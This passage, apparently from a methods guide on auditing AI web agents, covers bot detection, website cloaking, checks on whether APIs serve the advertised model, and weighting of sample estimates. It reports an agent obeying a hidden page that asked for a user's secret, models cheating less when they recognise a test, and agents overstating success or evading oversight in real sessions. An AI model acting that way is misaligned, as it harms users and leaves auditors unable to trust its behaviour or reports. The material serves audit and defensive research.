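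AudAgent's voting reduces some mistakes but can add others. Zheng and colleagues calculate that if four models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a statement that three of them find is about 94% likely to be in the policy. But models trained on similar text may well share errors. Voting can also discard a correct answer. Only DeepSeek found that the retention section of OpenAI's policy covered temporary chats, so the three-vote rule would have dropped that category. An auditor could then wrongly report the data as undisclosed.

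People disagree about these labels too. In Carrillo and colleagues' study, three researchers classified 100 data fields with an agreement score of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They disagreed, for example, about whether a field called "user_input" could capture a conversation. After they clarified their instructions, the score on the next 200 fields was 0.84.

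To check the model's answers, at least two people should label a sample without seeing them. They should read the whole policy, because the model may have missed the relevant sentence. The sample should include enough items with each label. A person should also review every case before the auditor accuses a provider of contradicting its own policy.

### From inconsistency to legal breach

An inconsistency is not necessarily illegal. Andow and colleagues explain that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to disclose either the recipients of personal data or the categories of recipients. California's privacy law also refers to categories. A policy that names only "service providers" might therefore comply in some cases, even though users learn little from it. Omitted and incorrect disclosures are more serious, and the US Federal Trade Commission has brought charges against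 app developers over both.

A flow can also match the policy and still be unlawful, for example if the company collects more than it needs. *AgentRaft* (2026) tested agents with 6,675 tools and classified 65.42% of the data fields they transmitted as redundant or sensitive. The paper treats this as evidence that agents often violate data minimisation, which limits collection to what a purpose requires. But the combined figure is not a rate of violations, because sensitive data can be necessary. A pharmacy, for example, needs to know which medicine a customer wants.

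*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) identifies four GDPR principles that software can check using records of an agent's actions: consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and erasure. For example, the software can detect that an agent called a marketing tool when the user had agreed only to customer support. This check requires knowing what the user agreed to, which an auditor does know for a test account. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that nobody has defined what would count as sufficient proof of compliance for agents in general.

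In the shopping-agent example, the auditor can report that Tallyworks received the email address on a certain date and that the policy at the time mentioned only "service providers". Whether the transfer was lawful could depend on which country's law applies, what the user had agreed to elsewhere and what the contract allowed Tallyworks to do with the address. A regulator may be able to demand that contract, but an outside auditor usually can't.

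## Measuring the effect of bot detection

Many websites use bot detection to refuse some automated visitors or treat them differently. This can affect both the auditor's crawler and the agent under test. The auditor loses data when a site blocks the crawler, but a block on the agent is a result to report, because the site would probably also block the agent when a customer used it.

### How websites recognise and treat bots

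A website receives information about a visitor in stages. It first gets the network address, which can show whether the connection comes from a home, a university or a data centre. The TLS handshake, which sets up encryption, comes next. The visitor's software starts it with an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods it supports, and the list's content and order vary between programs. If a visitor claims to be Chrome but sends a handshake typical of a simple download tool, the mismatch is good reason to suspect a bot.

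The page request then arrives with headers, which normally name the browser and its version. Once the page loads, its scripts can read browser properties such as the screen size, the fonts and the navigator.webdriver setting, which is true when automation software controls the browser. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent stood out partly because it reported 13 processor cores and a screen size that no other tool used.

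Behaviour takes longer to observe. Wang and colleagues found that all seven of their agents moved the pointer straight to whatever they clicked, while people's pointers travelled across the page. People also typed more slowly and less evenly.

A site that suspects a bot can deny the request, set a challenge, slow the visitor down or change the content. Akamai's *Handle adversarial bots*, a guide for customers of its bot-detection service, describes monitoring suspected bots first and taking action later, so a site may detect a crawler without blocking it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers both a challenge that the browser solves silently and a CAPTCHA that requires a person.

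Some responses to bot detection are hard for the visitor to notice. According to Akamai's *Bot Manager* page, a site can serve bots stored copies of its pages instead of live ones. DataDome, another bot-detection company, can tag suspicious requests so that the site hides some data or sends different content.

| Response | What the auditor's log may show |
| --- | --- |
| Denial | An error code, often 403 ("Forbidden") |
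| Challenge | A short verification page, or a pause before the real page |
| Delay | A slow page or a timeout |
| Altered content | A page that seems to have loaded normally |

The log alone can't reveal altered content, because the auditor has to compare what different visitors receive.

### When a block is a finding

Suppose an auditor sends a crawler to count the trackers on 100 shopping sites. If ten sites block the crawler, the auditor doesn't know what their pages contain, and leaving them out may bias the count. If the auditor instead sends an agent to buy something from each site and ten block it, the auditor learns that the agent couldn't use those ten.

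What an agent does after a site blocks it can also matter. In *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online tasks, one agent was supposed to apply for a rental on Zillow, but the site blocked it. The agent went to another rental site, typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and stopped. It failed the task, but a privacy auditor should also record that a company the user hadn't chosen received the search.

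Leaving out blocked runs can make an agent look better than it is. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) warns that sites such as Amazon show CAPTCHAs only some of the time, and that handling them inconsistently can skew success rates. It lists a success rate of 89% for Browser Use on 588 tasks, after 55 "impossible" tasks were removed, and says it is unknown how CAPTCHAs were handled. The 55 tasks may be unrelated to blocking, but counting them as failures would lower the rate to about 81%.

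The auditor's own setup can also cause a block. If the auditor runs a local agent on a rented server, a site may block it because of the server's address, and that block is an error in the audit. With a cloud agent, a block is more likely to reflect what customers experience.

### Earlier evidence from OpenWPM

Krumnow and colleagues compared OpenWPM with an ordinary copy of the same Firefox version and found differences that identify OpenWPM in every mode they tested. For example, when OpenWPM ran in a software container, it had only one font and listed VMware, which makes virtual machine software, as its graphics supplier.

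In 2020, they searched the 100,000 most popular websites for scripts that check for such signs. About 14% of front pages had these scripts, as did about 19% of sites when the search included up to three inner pages. Scripts on 356 sites checked for OpenWPM specifically.

To test whether detection affected results, they built a version of OpenWPM that hid these signs. They ran it alongside the standard version on 1,417 sites with detection scripts.

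| | Standard | Disguised | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 265,770 | 274,942 | +3% |
| Requests for audio and video | 378 | 552 | +46% |
| Share of requests that went to advertisers | 14.3% | 14.2% | Almost none |
| Cookies | 55,853 | 46,736 | −16% |
| Cookies suitable for tracking people | 5,307 | 2,282 | −57% |

The disguise would have made little difference to a study of advertising traffic, but a study of tracking cookies would have found fewer than half as many with the disguise as without it. The effect of bot detection therefore depends on what an audit measures, and a crawler that sites can recognise doesn't always encounter less tracking. Even so, 46 of the 60 peer-reviewed OpenWPM studies in Krumnow and colleagues' review ignored bot detection.

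### Blocking on 10,000 websites

More recent studies have the same gap. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) reviewed 81 web-crawling papers published between 2020 and 2025 at leading security, privacy and measurement venues. It found that 83% did not discuss blocking, only 5% reported how often it happened, and 47% did not state whether the browser ran headless (without a visible window).

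The researchers then measured blocking themselves by visiting the homepages of the top 10,000 sites in the Tranco ranking in late February and early March 2026. They used Chromium and Firefox, each in headless mode and with a visible window. All four configurations ran from a data centre in Nuremberg and used the automation tool Playwright with its default settings. The researchers counted a reply with error code 403, 429 ("Too Many Requests") or 503 ("Service Unavailable") as a "soft block".

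| Browser | Pages loaded | Soft blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chromium, headless | 5,550 | 1,521 (15.2%) |
| Chromium, visible window | 6,435 | 721 (7.2%) |
| Firefox, headless | 6,462 | 678 (6.8%) |
| Firefox, visible window | 6,457 | 677 (6.8%) |

These percentages understate how often working websites blocked the crawler, because in each configuration more than 2,000 of the 10,000 domains failed for other reasons, such as a missing address record. Among sites that replied, about a fifth blocked headless Chromium and just under a tenth blocked each of the other configurations.

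Headless Chromium does worse mainly because it identifies itself as "HeadlessChrome" in its headers. Gundelach and colleagues revisited 798 sites that had sent error 403 only to headless Chromium, using the headers of the visible version. Of the 784 that replied, 590 (75%) no longer blocked it. Random variation between visits probably explains little of this, because it should also have produced many sites that blocked only the visible version. Among sites that replied to both versions, only 14 did so, compared with 772 that blocked only headless Chromium.

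Blocking also varied with the company whose network served the site.

| Company | Sites in the sample | Blocked at least one configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare | 2,128 | 37.0% |
| Akamai | 417 | 26.4% |
| Amazon | 1,720 | 16.3% |
| Fastly | 321 | 15.6% |
| Microsoft | 162 | 14.8% |
| Google | 531 | 5.1% |

An auditor who uses a visible browser should expect lower rates than these, which count every site that blocked at least one of the four configurations. Across all companies, 1,554 sites did so, but only 750 blocked any configuration other than headless Chromium.

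Gundelach and colleagues attribute the blocking to bot detection on 82% of the sites where it occurred. Of all the blocking sites, 59% sent a reply that matched a known bot-detection product, and 23% blocked only some configurations. The remaining 18% blocked every configuration that got a reply, which could also be due to regional restrictions or a server fault. Akamai's blocks were especially hard to identify, because 103 of its 110 blocking sites sent a generic error page.

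The researchers argue that careful sampling can't correct these losses, because nobody knows which company serves a site before crawling it. But they used only address records to match most of the top million domains to companies, and an auditor could do the same before crawling. The harder problem is that the auditor doesn't know what the blocked pages contain.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 sites use a bot-detection company that blocks 37% of a crawler's visits, while the other 600 sites block 5%. A tracker is on half of the first group and a fifth of the second, or 32% of all sites. The crawl loads 252 sites from the first group and 570 from the second, and finds the tracker on 29% of them. Weighting the results by group brings the estimate back to 32%, but only if the blocked sites resemble the loaded sites in the same group, which the crawl can't test.

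The study covered only homepages, had no human visitors for comparison and missed any challenge or altered page that arrived without an error code. Sakib and colleagues included human visitors and found that refusals rose after the homepage. On inner pages that both people and crawlers visited, sites refused people at most 0.4% of the time and crawlers using standard Playwright 3.9–7.2% of the time.

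### Telling agents apart

The signals that sites use to block bots could also help an auditor work out which agent made an unexpected visit to a honeysite. Two 2026 studies tested how well this works.

Fayolle and colleagues sent their six agents, three browser automation tools and three simple scrapers to honeysites with different defences. They also visited the sites by hand from the computers that ran the local agents. This produced 1,383 usable visits. After removing the scrapers' visits, they trained a classifier on 80% of the remaining visits and tested it on the other 20%.

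*Whose Agent Are You?* sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each, and also recorded 30 people and three traditional crawlers. It tested the classifier on each run after training it on the others.

| Evidence | Accuracy in Fayolle and colleagues | Accuracy in *Whose Agent Are You?* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network address | 60% | Not tested alone |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 86% |
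| Handshake | 45% | 77% |
| Headers | Not tested alone | 82% |
| Browser properties | 93% | Not tested |
| Behaviour on the page | Not tested | 100% |
| All evidence in the study | 99.3% | 100% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different agents and features. For example, Fayolle and colleagues included headers among the browser properties.

In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, network addresses and handshakes together were enough to identify every cloud agent. Local agents were harder to tell apart because they used the same connections and similar browsers. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost identical handshakes and headers. The paper's classifier never correctly identified Google's agent from handshakes alone or headers alone, but it could separate all three agents by mouse movements and typing.

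A website may not block an agent even if a classifier can recognise it. Some agents passed every defence that Fayolle and colleagues tested. Of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues studied, Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself.

### Why near-perfect accuracy may not last

These classifiers could only assign labels from a fixed list of visitors. On a public website, they would mislabel any agent that wasn't on the list. Agents also change, and *Whose Agent Are You?* did not test the classifiers on later versions.

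The classifiers may also have learned to recognise the test equipment. Fayolle and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on visits from the same computers. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, the 30 participants used the researchers' laptop, so the handshakes and headers in the human group vary far less than those of real visitors.

The classifier could have used other clues from the test pages. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, four of the six agents skipped the same exercise in every run, and the behavioural data included which pages each visitor had opened. That clue would not help identify agents on a site with different pages.

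Wang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this problem. They trained a classifier on two tasks and tested it on a third. When the classifier used behaviour alone, its combined score for precision and recall fell from almost 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties kept the score at 0.93 or higher, but those properties came from the same test computers, so this result may also be too optimistic.

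A classifier that rarely mislabels people can still flag more people than agents on a real website, where most visitors may be people. Suppose a site receives 100 visits from agents and 9,900 from people. If a classifier finds every agent but mislabels 2% of the people, it flags 298 visits, of which only 100 are from agents, a precision of 34%. Testing a classifier on 30 people without a mistake doesn't rule out a 2% error rate, since the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

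An auditor can use fingerprints to support other evidence, such as a visit to a unique address given to one agent. Fingerprints are much weaker evidence of how many agents visit a public site.

### Checks an auditor should run

The auditor should log the outcome of every page request, including inner pages, along with the company that serves the site. It helps to save the error code, the page text and a screenshot, since a generic error page may be a block and a challenge may arrive without an error code. But a bot-detection script on a page doesn't mean the site refused the visitor. Sakib and colleagues found hidden challenge elements on 17–24% of their agents' pages, even though sites rarely refused the agents there.

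To find out whether the crawler's configuration is causing blocks, the auditor can visit a sample of sites with at least two browsers, from the same network address and close together in time. If a site repeatedly refuses one browser but accepts another, bot detection is the likely cause. Repeating the visits from a home connection shows how much the network address matters. The auditor can also open some of the refused pages by hand to check whether the site is down.

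Blocking can also change during an audit, so the auditor should count refusals in the weekly scripted crawl of fixed pages. If refusals increase, the sites may have changed or begun to recognise the crawler.

Gundelach and colleagues recommend that every study report at least four things:

- the browser, its version and whether it ran headless
- the rate of blocking or failure
- the companies that serve the sites in the sample
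- any measures the researchers took to hide the automation, or chose not to take

An agent audit should report how often sites blocked the crawler separately from how often they blocked each agent, and describe what each agent did after being blocked. It should also state whether its percentages include blocked visits.

### Disguising a crawler or declaring it

A disguised crawler may reach more pages without producing better data. In Sakib and colleagues' crawls, automation software that was harder to detect was refused less often but missed no fewer trackers. A fuller disguise left uncertain records of script activity on 83% of pages, compared with 8% for the ordinary crawler, so the researchers could not reliably measure fingerprinting. Fayolle and colleagues also found that agents' "stealth" modes often made them easier to detect.

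A declared crawler names itself and gives a contact address, so a site's owner can ask questions or refuse the visits. This is more respectful than crawling anonymously, but it can bias the results. Sites that admit the crawler may differ from those that don't, and an owner who knows about the audit could make the site behave better than usual.

The ethical objection to disguising a crawler is that it overrides a site's decision to refuse bots. Any crawl also burdens other people. *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026), a study of web tracking, lists the server resources and energy used, and the advertising budgets spent on ads that no customer sees. It describes the burden as minor because each crawler visited each page only once.

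Researchers have defended crawling that is harder to detect in different ways. Krumnow and colleagues published their disguised version of OpenWPM and acknowledged that others could misuse it, but argued that sites would still have defences such as rate limits. Sakib and colleagues did not follow robots.txt because they were studying ordinary browsing rather than indexing pages. They limited each crawler to ten pages per site, with typical gaps of about 10 to 27 seconds between pages. Slow crawling reduces the burden on a site, but the owner may still object to the visit.

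For most audits, a slow crawl with a visible browser and its normal headers is a reasonable compromise. In Gundelach and colleagues' test, switching Chromium from headless mode to a visible window halved the number of blocks without any disguise. The auditor can add a smaller declared crawl of the same sites to see whether they treat it differently. Disguising the crawler needs a specific justification, such as a research question about what sites hide from bots. The agent under test should keep the identity its provider gave it, because a disguise would change the product the auditor is trying to measure.

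## Testing for cloaking by websites and providers

A website that cloaks can serve bots an altered page without leaving any sign of it in the auditor's log. An agent's provider could similarly run the agent differently for users who look like auditors. The two need different tests, because the first misleads the auditor about what agents encounter on the web and the second about the agent itself.

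### How researchers caught websites cloaking against Google

Cloaking was a problem for search engines long before agents existed. A site would show Google's crawler a harmless page to rank well, but show people a shop selling counterfeit handbags. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Cloak of Visibility*, obtained ten cloaking programs from underground sellers, at prices from $167 to $13,188. One came with a list of more than 50 million network addresses to deceive, including those of 30 security companies and of universities such as MIT. Cloaking sites may therefore easily recognise an academic who crawls from a campus network.

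The researchers then built a detector that visited each page with 11 browser profiles, ranging from an imitation of Google's crawler on Google's own network to Chrome on a home connection. It compared the text, structure, images, screenshots and network requests across each pair of profiles. Many pages that don't cloak also change from one visit to the next, so each profile visited three times, and the detector compared the differences between profiles with the differences across a single profile's visits.

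The detector classified 95.5% of 94,946 labeled pages correctly. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the legitimate pages and missed 18% of the cloaked ones. The researchers then ran it on 135,577 search results and ads. It flagged 11.7% of the search results for luxury goods and 4.9% of the ads for weight-loss products and popular apps. They chose those terms because cloakers target them, so neither figure describes the web as a whole.

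The error rates matter when cloaking is rare. If they were the same for the ads as for the labelled pages, the true share of cloaked ads would be (4.9 − 0.9) / (82 − 0.9), or about 4.9%. This would match the measured share because the misses and false alarms cancel out, but about one in six of the flagged ads would not be cloaked. For the search results, the same correction raises the share from 11.7% to about 13.3%.

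Some false alarms arose because a page changed between visits, or because Cloudflare showed one of the profiles a "checking your browser" screen. An agent auditor can avoid many of these errors by making the visits close together and excluding challenge pages. Comparing only the final addresses would miss much of the cloaking, since 61% of the cloaked ads kept the same address and changed only the content.

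### Paired visits

In the simplest version of this test for agents, the agent visits each page once and an ordinary browser visits it twice, all at nearly the same time. A person should operate the ordinary browser if possible, because a site may recognise an automated one and cloak against it too. All three visits should come from the same region and be made in random order. The two ordinary visits need separate network addresses, because two of the cloaking programs Invernizzi and colleagues examined treated anyone who returned within 24 hours as a crawler.

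The auditor decides in advance what counts as a difference, such as a changed price, a missing product or extra instructions in the text. Here is an invented result for 500 pages:

| Comparison | Pages that differ | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two ordinary visits | 60 | 12% |
| Agent and first ordinary visit | 100 | 20% |
| Excess | 40 | 8 percentage points |

An agent visit and an ordinary visit get different content on 20% of pages, but two ordinary visits also get different content on 12%. The excess is 8 percentage points, so an auditor who made only the agent comparison would overstate how many pages serve agents different content.

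The uncertainty depends on how many pages differ in both comparisons. If 45 do, then 55 pages differ only for the agent and 15 only between the ordinary visits, and the 95% interval for the excess is about 5 to 11 points. The excess slightly understates the share of pages with agent-specific content, because some of those pages would have varied anyway. If cloaking and natural variation are independent, the share is 8 / 88, or about 9%.

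These figures don't identify which pages are responsible. To find them, the auditor can visit each of the 100 pages five more times with the agent and five more times with the ordinary browser. Suppose a page has two versions, and the agent always gets one while the browser always gets the other. If each version went to five of the ten visits at random, this split would occur only 0.8% of the time, so fewer than one of the 100 pages should show it by chance.

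Even a consistent difference between pages may have an innocent cause, such as the visitor's language or screen size. With a cloud agent, the auditor often can't save the page the agent received and has to rely on the agent's answer. The agent may have misread a price, or its provider may have supplied an old copy of the page. The auditor can measure how often these errors happen by including some pages from a honeysite, where the auditor knows the correct answer.

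### Agent-specific content on real websites

There is good evidence that websites treat bots differently, but much less evidence that they show agents altered content. *Whose Agent Are You?* mentions misleading content among the countermeasures sites use against bots but does not measure how common it is. Krumnow and colleagues' disguised crawler requested more audio and video than their recognisable one, which suggests that some sites give known bots less content. However, both crawlers followed scripts and predate today's agents.

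Figures on blocking are not evidence of cloaking, though they are easily mistaken for it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers between July 2025 and January 2026. Those sites refused the crawlers openly, and the figure covers crawlers that collect pages in bulk rather than agents carrying out tasks for users.

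Some agent-specific content is meant to help agents. Chen and colleagues cite Cloudflare's documentation for Markdown for Agents, a feature that offers software a simplified text version of a page. A paired test that compared the raw files would flag every page with this feature, so the auditor should compare the facts in each version, such as the price.

Harmful cloaking against agents is possible. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, built an internal test site that showed people ordinary documentation and showed agents a version asking for a secret stored on the user's machine. The coding agent Cursor complied when running each of the three models tested. A user who checked the site by hand would see nothing wrong, because people get the harmless page, the reverse of search cloaking. A test of one site and one agent can't show how often this happens on the public web, which Zychlinski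 leaves to future work.

### Volkswagen's test software and its limits as an analogy

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting them with software that recognised emissions tests from clues such as speed and steering. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found a gap between test and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with onboard measuring equipment.

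Auditors can apply this method to agents by running the same product under test conditions and ordinary ones and comparing the results, but agents differ from Volkswagen's cars in several ways. Volkswagen's engineers wrote a rule to detect the test, whereas a language model may infer that it is being tested without anyone having intended it. Investigators could also keep a car and examine its software, but a provider can change an agent overnight or run different versions for different accounts. An agent may also look worse under test than in ordinary use, whereas the cars looked better.

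### Testing whether a service runs the advertised model

A dishonest provider could save money by quietly answering some requests with a cheaper model, and could spare the requests that look like an audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out the problem for APIs, the interfaces through which other software calls a model. For any prompt x, the advertised model gives each possible answer y with some probability. The null hypothesis is that the service's answers follow the same probabilities:

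P_actual(y | x) = P_advertised(y | x) for every prompt x

Honest providers often fail this strict version, because they choose settings that change the text. The most familiar is temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for such settings. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising that model finds each answer from the service:

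z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor then picks the temperature that brings these scores closest to zero overall. An honest provider's settings tend to affect all the answers together, and this step removes most such shifts. Answers from another model should still stand out individually, so the auditor counts the answers with z above 3. The service fails the test if that count is higher than the advertised model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

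The test used 200 requests, cost less than $0.16 in API charges, and had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% across 26 apparently honest services. When a substitute model wrote about 20 of the 200 answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, the test almost never caught the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model served from the developer's own platform. It caught that release 69% of the time when another company served it, so detection depends on how a model is served as well as which model it is.

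Auditors can run this test on few commercial agents, because they need the advertised model's weights (the numbers that define it), which most leading providers don't publish. Agents also complicate the test by adding their own instructions and returning actions as well as text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out another weakness: a provider could recognise unusual audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Test prompts should therefore resemble ordinary requests.

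A provider can also keep the advertised model and change what it does. In June 2026, Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the safety report for Claude Fable 5, which said that Anthropic had made the model less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Within two days of the report's release, the company apologised and promised to make the measures visible, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes the revision in its changelog. The case shows that a major provider can reduce a model's performance on selected requests without users knowing. The trigger was the subject of the request, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic singled out auditors, but an auditor whose tasks involved AI development could have measured the weakened version.

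### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three leading companies beat its predecessors. Part of the signal came from the style of the model that wrote the transcript, which explained about 11% of the variation in scores for the real conversations.

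Those models answered a direct question, so the study doesn't show whether they would consider the question unprompted, or act differently if they did. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

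*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. The tasks involved warnings, restrictions and obstacles that an agent should handle carefully. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation measured moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

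*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the older Fable 5.1. The comparison uses a single artificial task and peralice calls the work very tentative, but a finding about one model's evaluation awareness may not hold for its successor.

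Developers' own reports don't settle how much being tested changes an agent's behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness shaping a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic reported neither the size nor the direction of the effect, both of which an outsider would need to correct for it.

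A privacy audit could understate or overstate how readily an agent discloses personal data. A model that detects a privacy test might withhold an email address that it would give a real shop. If it classifies the shop as fake, it might give the address because nobody could be harmed. A bare page with two links and an invented customer could trigger either response.

Auditors can search an agent's visible reasoning for remarks about being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often such remarks appear in evaluations and in real traffic, but warns that a model may be aware of being tested without mentioning it.

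### Separating the possible causes of a gap

Suppose an agent behaves differently in an auditor's accounts and in those of ordinary users. Several causes could produce the same gap.

| Cause | What differs | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate special treatment | The provider has flagged the auditor's network, accounts or prompts | Vary those signs at random and keep the tasks the same |
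| Personalisation | Ordinary accounts have histories and saved preferences | Give both groups the same history and settings |
| Staged release | Some accounts have a newer version | Repeat the test after the release reaches everyone |
| The model's own inference | The task looks artificial | Keep the accounts the same and make the task more realistic |

For example, an auditor could create 40 accounts and give 20 of them, chosen at random, a university email address and network, and the other 20 an ordinary mailbox and home connection. All 40 run the same shopping task on a honeysite. Suppose the agent gives away the user's phone number in 3 of the university accounts and 12 of the others. By Fisher's exact test, the probability of a gap at least this large would be less than 1% if the email address and network made no difference.

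The honeysite matters because a real shop might itself treat the two networks differently. Even so, the result wouldn't establish the provider's motive, because a fraud filter that restricts unusual accounts could produce the same gap as a rule written to fool researchers. Only the provider's internal records could distinguish the two.

### Ordinary accounts, realistic tasks, donated records and surprise

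The most basic precaution is to sign up and pay as a customer would, from a home connection, and use the account for everyday tasks before the audit starts. This makes it harder for the provider to recognise the auditor, but the model may still behave differently if the task itself looks suspicious. Some providers' terms may also restrict such accounts.

Realistic tasks help keep an audit from being recognised. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes removing identifying details from real conversations and replaying the start of each with a new model. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can use public collections of conversations. In related work, OpenAI reran about 100,000 conversations from one such collection, WildChat, on five of its models and compared the rates of bad behaviour with its estimates from production. An outside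 auditor could rerun the same conversations but couldn't make that comparison without production data. OpenAI was also concerned that older conversations might not reflect how people use AI now. Agents are harder to replay than chats because the websites and files they used may have changed.

With data donation, volunteers share records of what an agent did for them, so auditors don't need to run a test. If the volunteers made the records before the audit began, neither the provider nor the model could have been reacting to it. The idea has a precedent in work on search cloaking. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed using real people's browsers to check what a crawler had received, and *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) described a detection system based on users' own machines.

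*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and others from the research organisation Transluce's own use of agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight. The people whose sessions were available may differ from other users, so these rates may not apply more widely. Volunteers may also leave out their most private sessions, which are the most relevant to a privacy audit. Session logs usually record the agent's actions but not every tracker that its browser contacted.

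Donated records are most useful for checking the auditor's own runs. If an agent discloses a phone number in 30% of test purchases but 5% of purchases in donated records, the auditor should first compare the two rates for similar shops and forms, then consider whether the test changed the agent's behaviour.

Making an audit hard to anticipate takes comparatively little effort. The auditor can spread runs over random days, change the wording each time and contact the provider only after data collection ends. It is also worth rerunning the same tasks after publication, though an improvement could mean either that the provider fixed the problem or that it learned to recognise the published test. New tasks of the same kind can help distinguish between these explanations.

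### What a null result can exclude

A paired test that finds no excess can rule out widespread cloaking, but not a few cloaked pages. If the agent comparison in the earlier example had also found 60 differing pages, 45 of which also differed in the ordinary comparison, the 95% interval would extend about 2 percentage points either side of zero, or about ten of the 500 pages. The result would also apply only to the agent, network and time tested.

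Inspecting every difference by hand gives a tighter limit. If the auditor finds no agent-specific content on 500 randomly chosen pages, the true share of pages with such content is probably below 0.6%. If the inspection misses 18% of cases, as the detector for search cloaking did, the limit rises to about 0.7%.

Comparisons between accounts are usually much weaker because they involve fewer accounts. If the agent disclosed the phone number in 4 of 20 university accounts and 4 of 20 ordinary ones, the confidence interval would still allow a difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction. More accounts would narrow the interval, but if the provider had recognised both groups as tests, or the model had treated the task as equally suspicious in both, the groups would match each other and still differ from real users. An auditor who finds no gap should therefore compare the results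 with donated records as well.

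## Turning recorded runs into an ecosystem estimate

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of the 5,000 agents on a list send personal data to companies that their privacy policies don't mention. The auditor tests a sample, and a classifier (a person, a program or a language model) flags each agent whose records seem to contain such a flow. Here is an invented result:

| | Popular agents | Other agents |
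| --- | --- | --- |
| On the list | 200 | 4,800 |
| Sampled | 100 | 200 |
| Completed the tasks | 90 | 150 |
| Flagged | 45 | 30 |
| Flagged share of completed agents | 50% | 20% |

The auditor sampled half of the popular agents but only one in 24 of the others, because a simple random sample of 300 would have contained only about 12 popular agents. The auditor has to correct for these unequal rates before the results can describe the whole list.

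### Three rates from one sample

| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31% | 75 / 240 | What share of the tested agents did the classifier flag? |
| 21.2% | (200 × 50% + 4,800 × 20%) / 5,000 | What share of the agents on the list would it flag? |
| 44% | 80% × 50% + 20% × 20% | What share of use involves agents it would flag, if popular agents carry 80% of use? |

The pooled rate of 31% depends on how many agents of each kind the auditor tested, so it is of little interest to anyone else. The rate weighted by agents would suit a store that has to review every listing. The rate weighted by use is closer to what users experience, but it is not the share of sessions in which data leaks. If flagged agents sent the data in a fifth of their sessions, about 9% of all sessions would be affected.

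Good evidence suggests that weighting by group works. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills from two marketplaces. They deliberately oversampled some kinds, such as skills with scripts, and 38.7% of the 1,218 skills in their sample had a vulnerability. Weighting lowered the figure to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% they got by running their detector on the full set of 31,132 skills.

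Weighting by use requires usage data, and outsiders often have only download counts. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. In June 2026 it listed 65,175 skills, and the top 10% had received 46.93% of all downloads. If half of those and a fifth of the rest had a particular flaw, it would affect 23% of skills but 34% of downloads. However, download totals are only a rough measure of use, and they favour older skills.

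Popular items sometimes have lower rates. Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner flagged 19.29% of the skills they checked on the Skills.sh marketplace, but only 16.16% of those with more than 1,000 installs. Counting by code repository instead of by skill made a much bigger difference. The rate rose to 45.89% when a repository counted as flagged if any of its skills was flagged, because a repository with many skills has many chances to trigger a scanner.

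All these weights depend on the list. If capture-recapture suggests that the list misses many obscure agents, the 21.2% rate applies to the list but probably not to the whole population.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The classifier will miss some real flows and flag some agents that have none. Its sensitivity (another name for recall) is the share of agents with the flow that it flags. Its specificity is the share of agents without the flow that it correctly passes. If the auditor knows both, the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease surveys, gives an estimate of the true rate:

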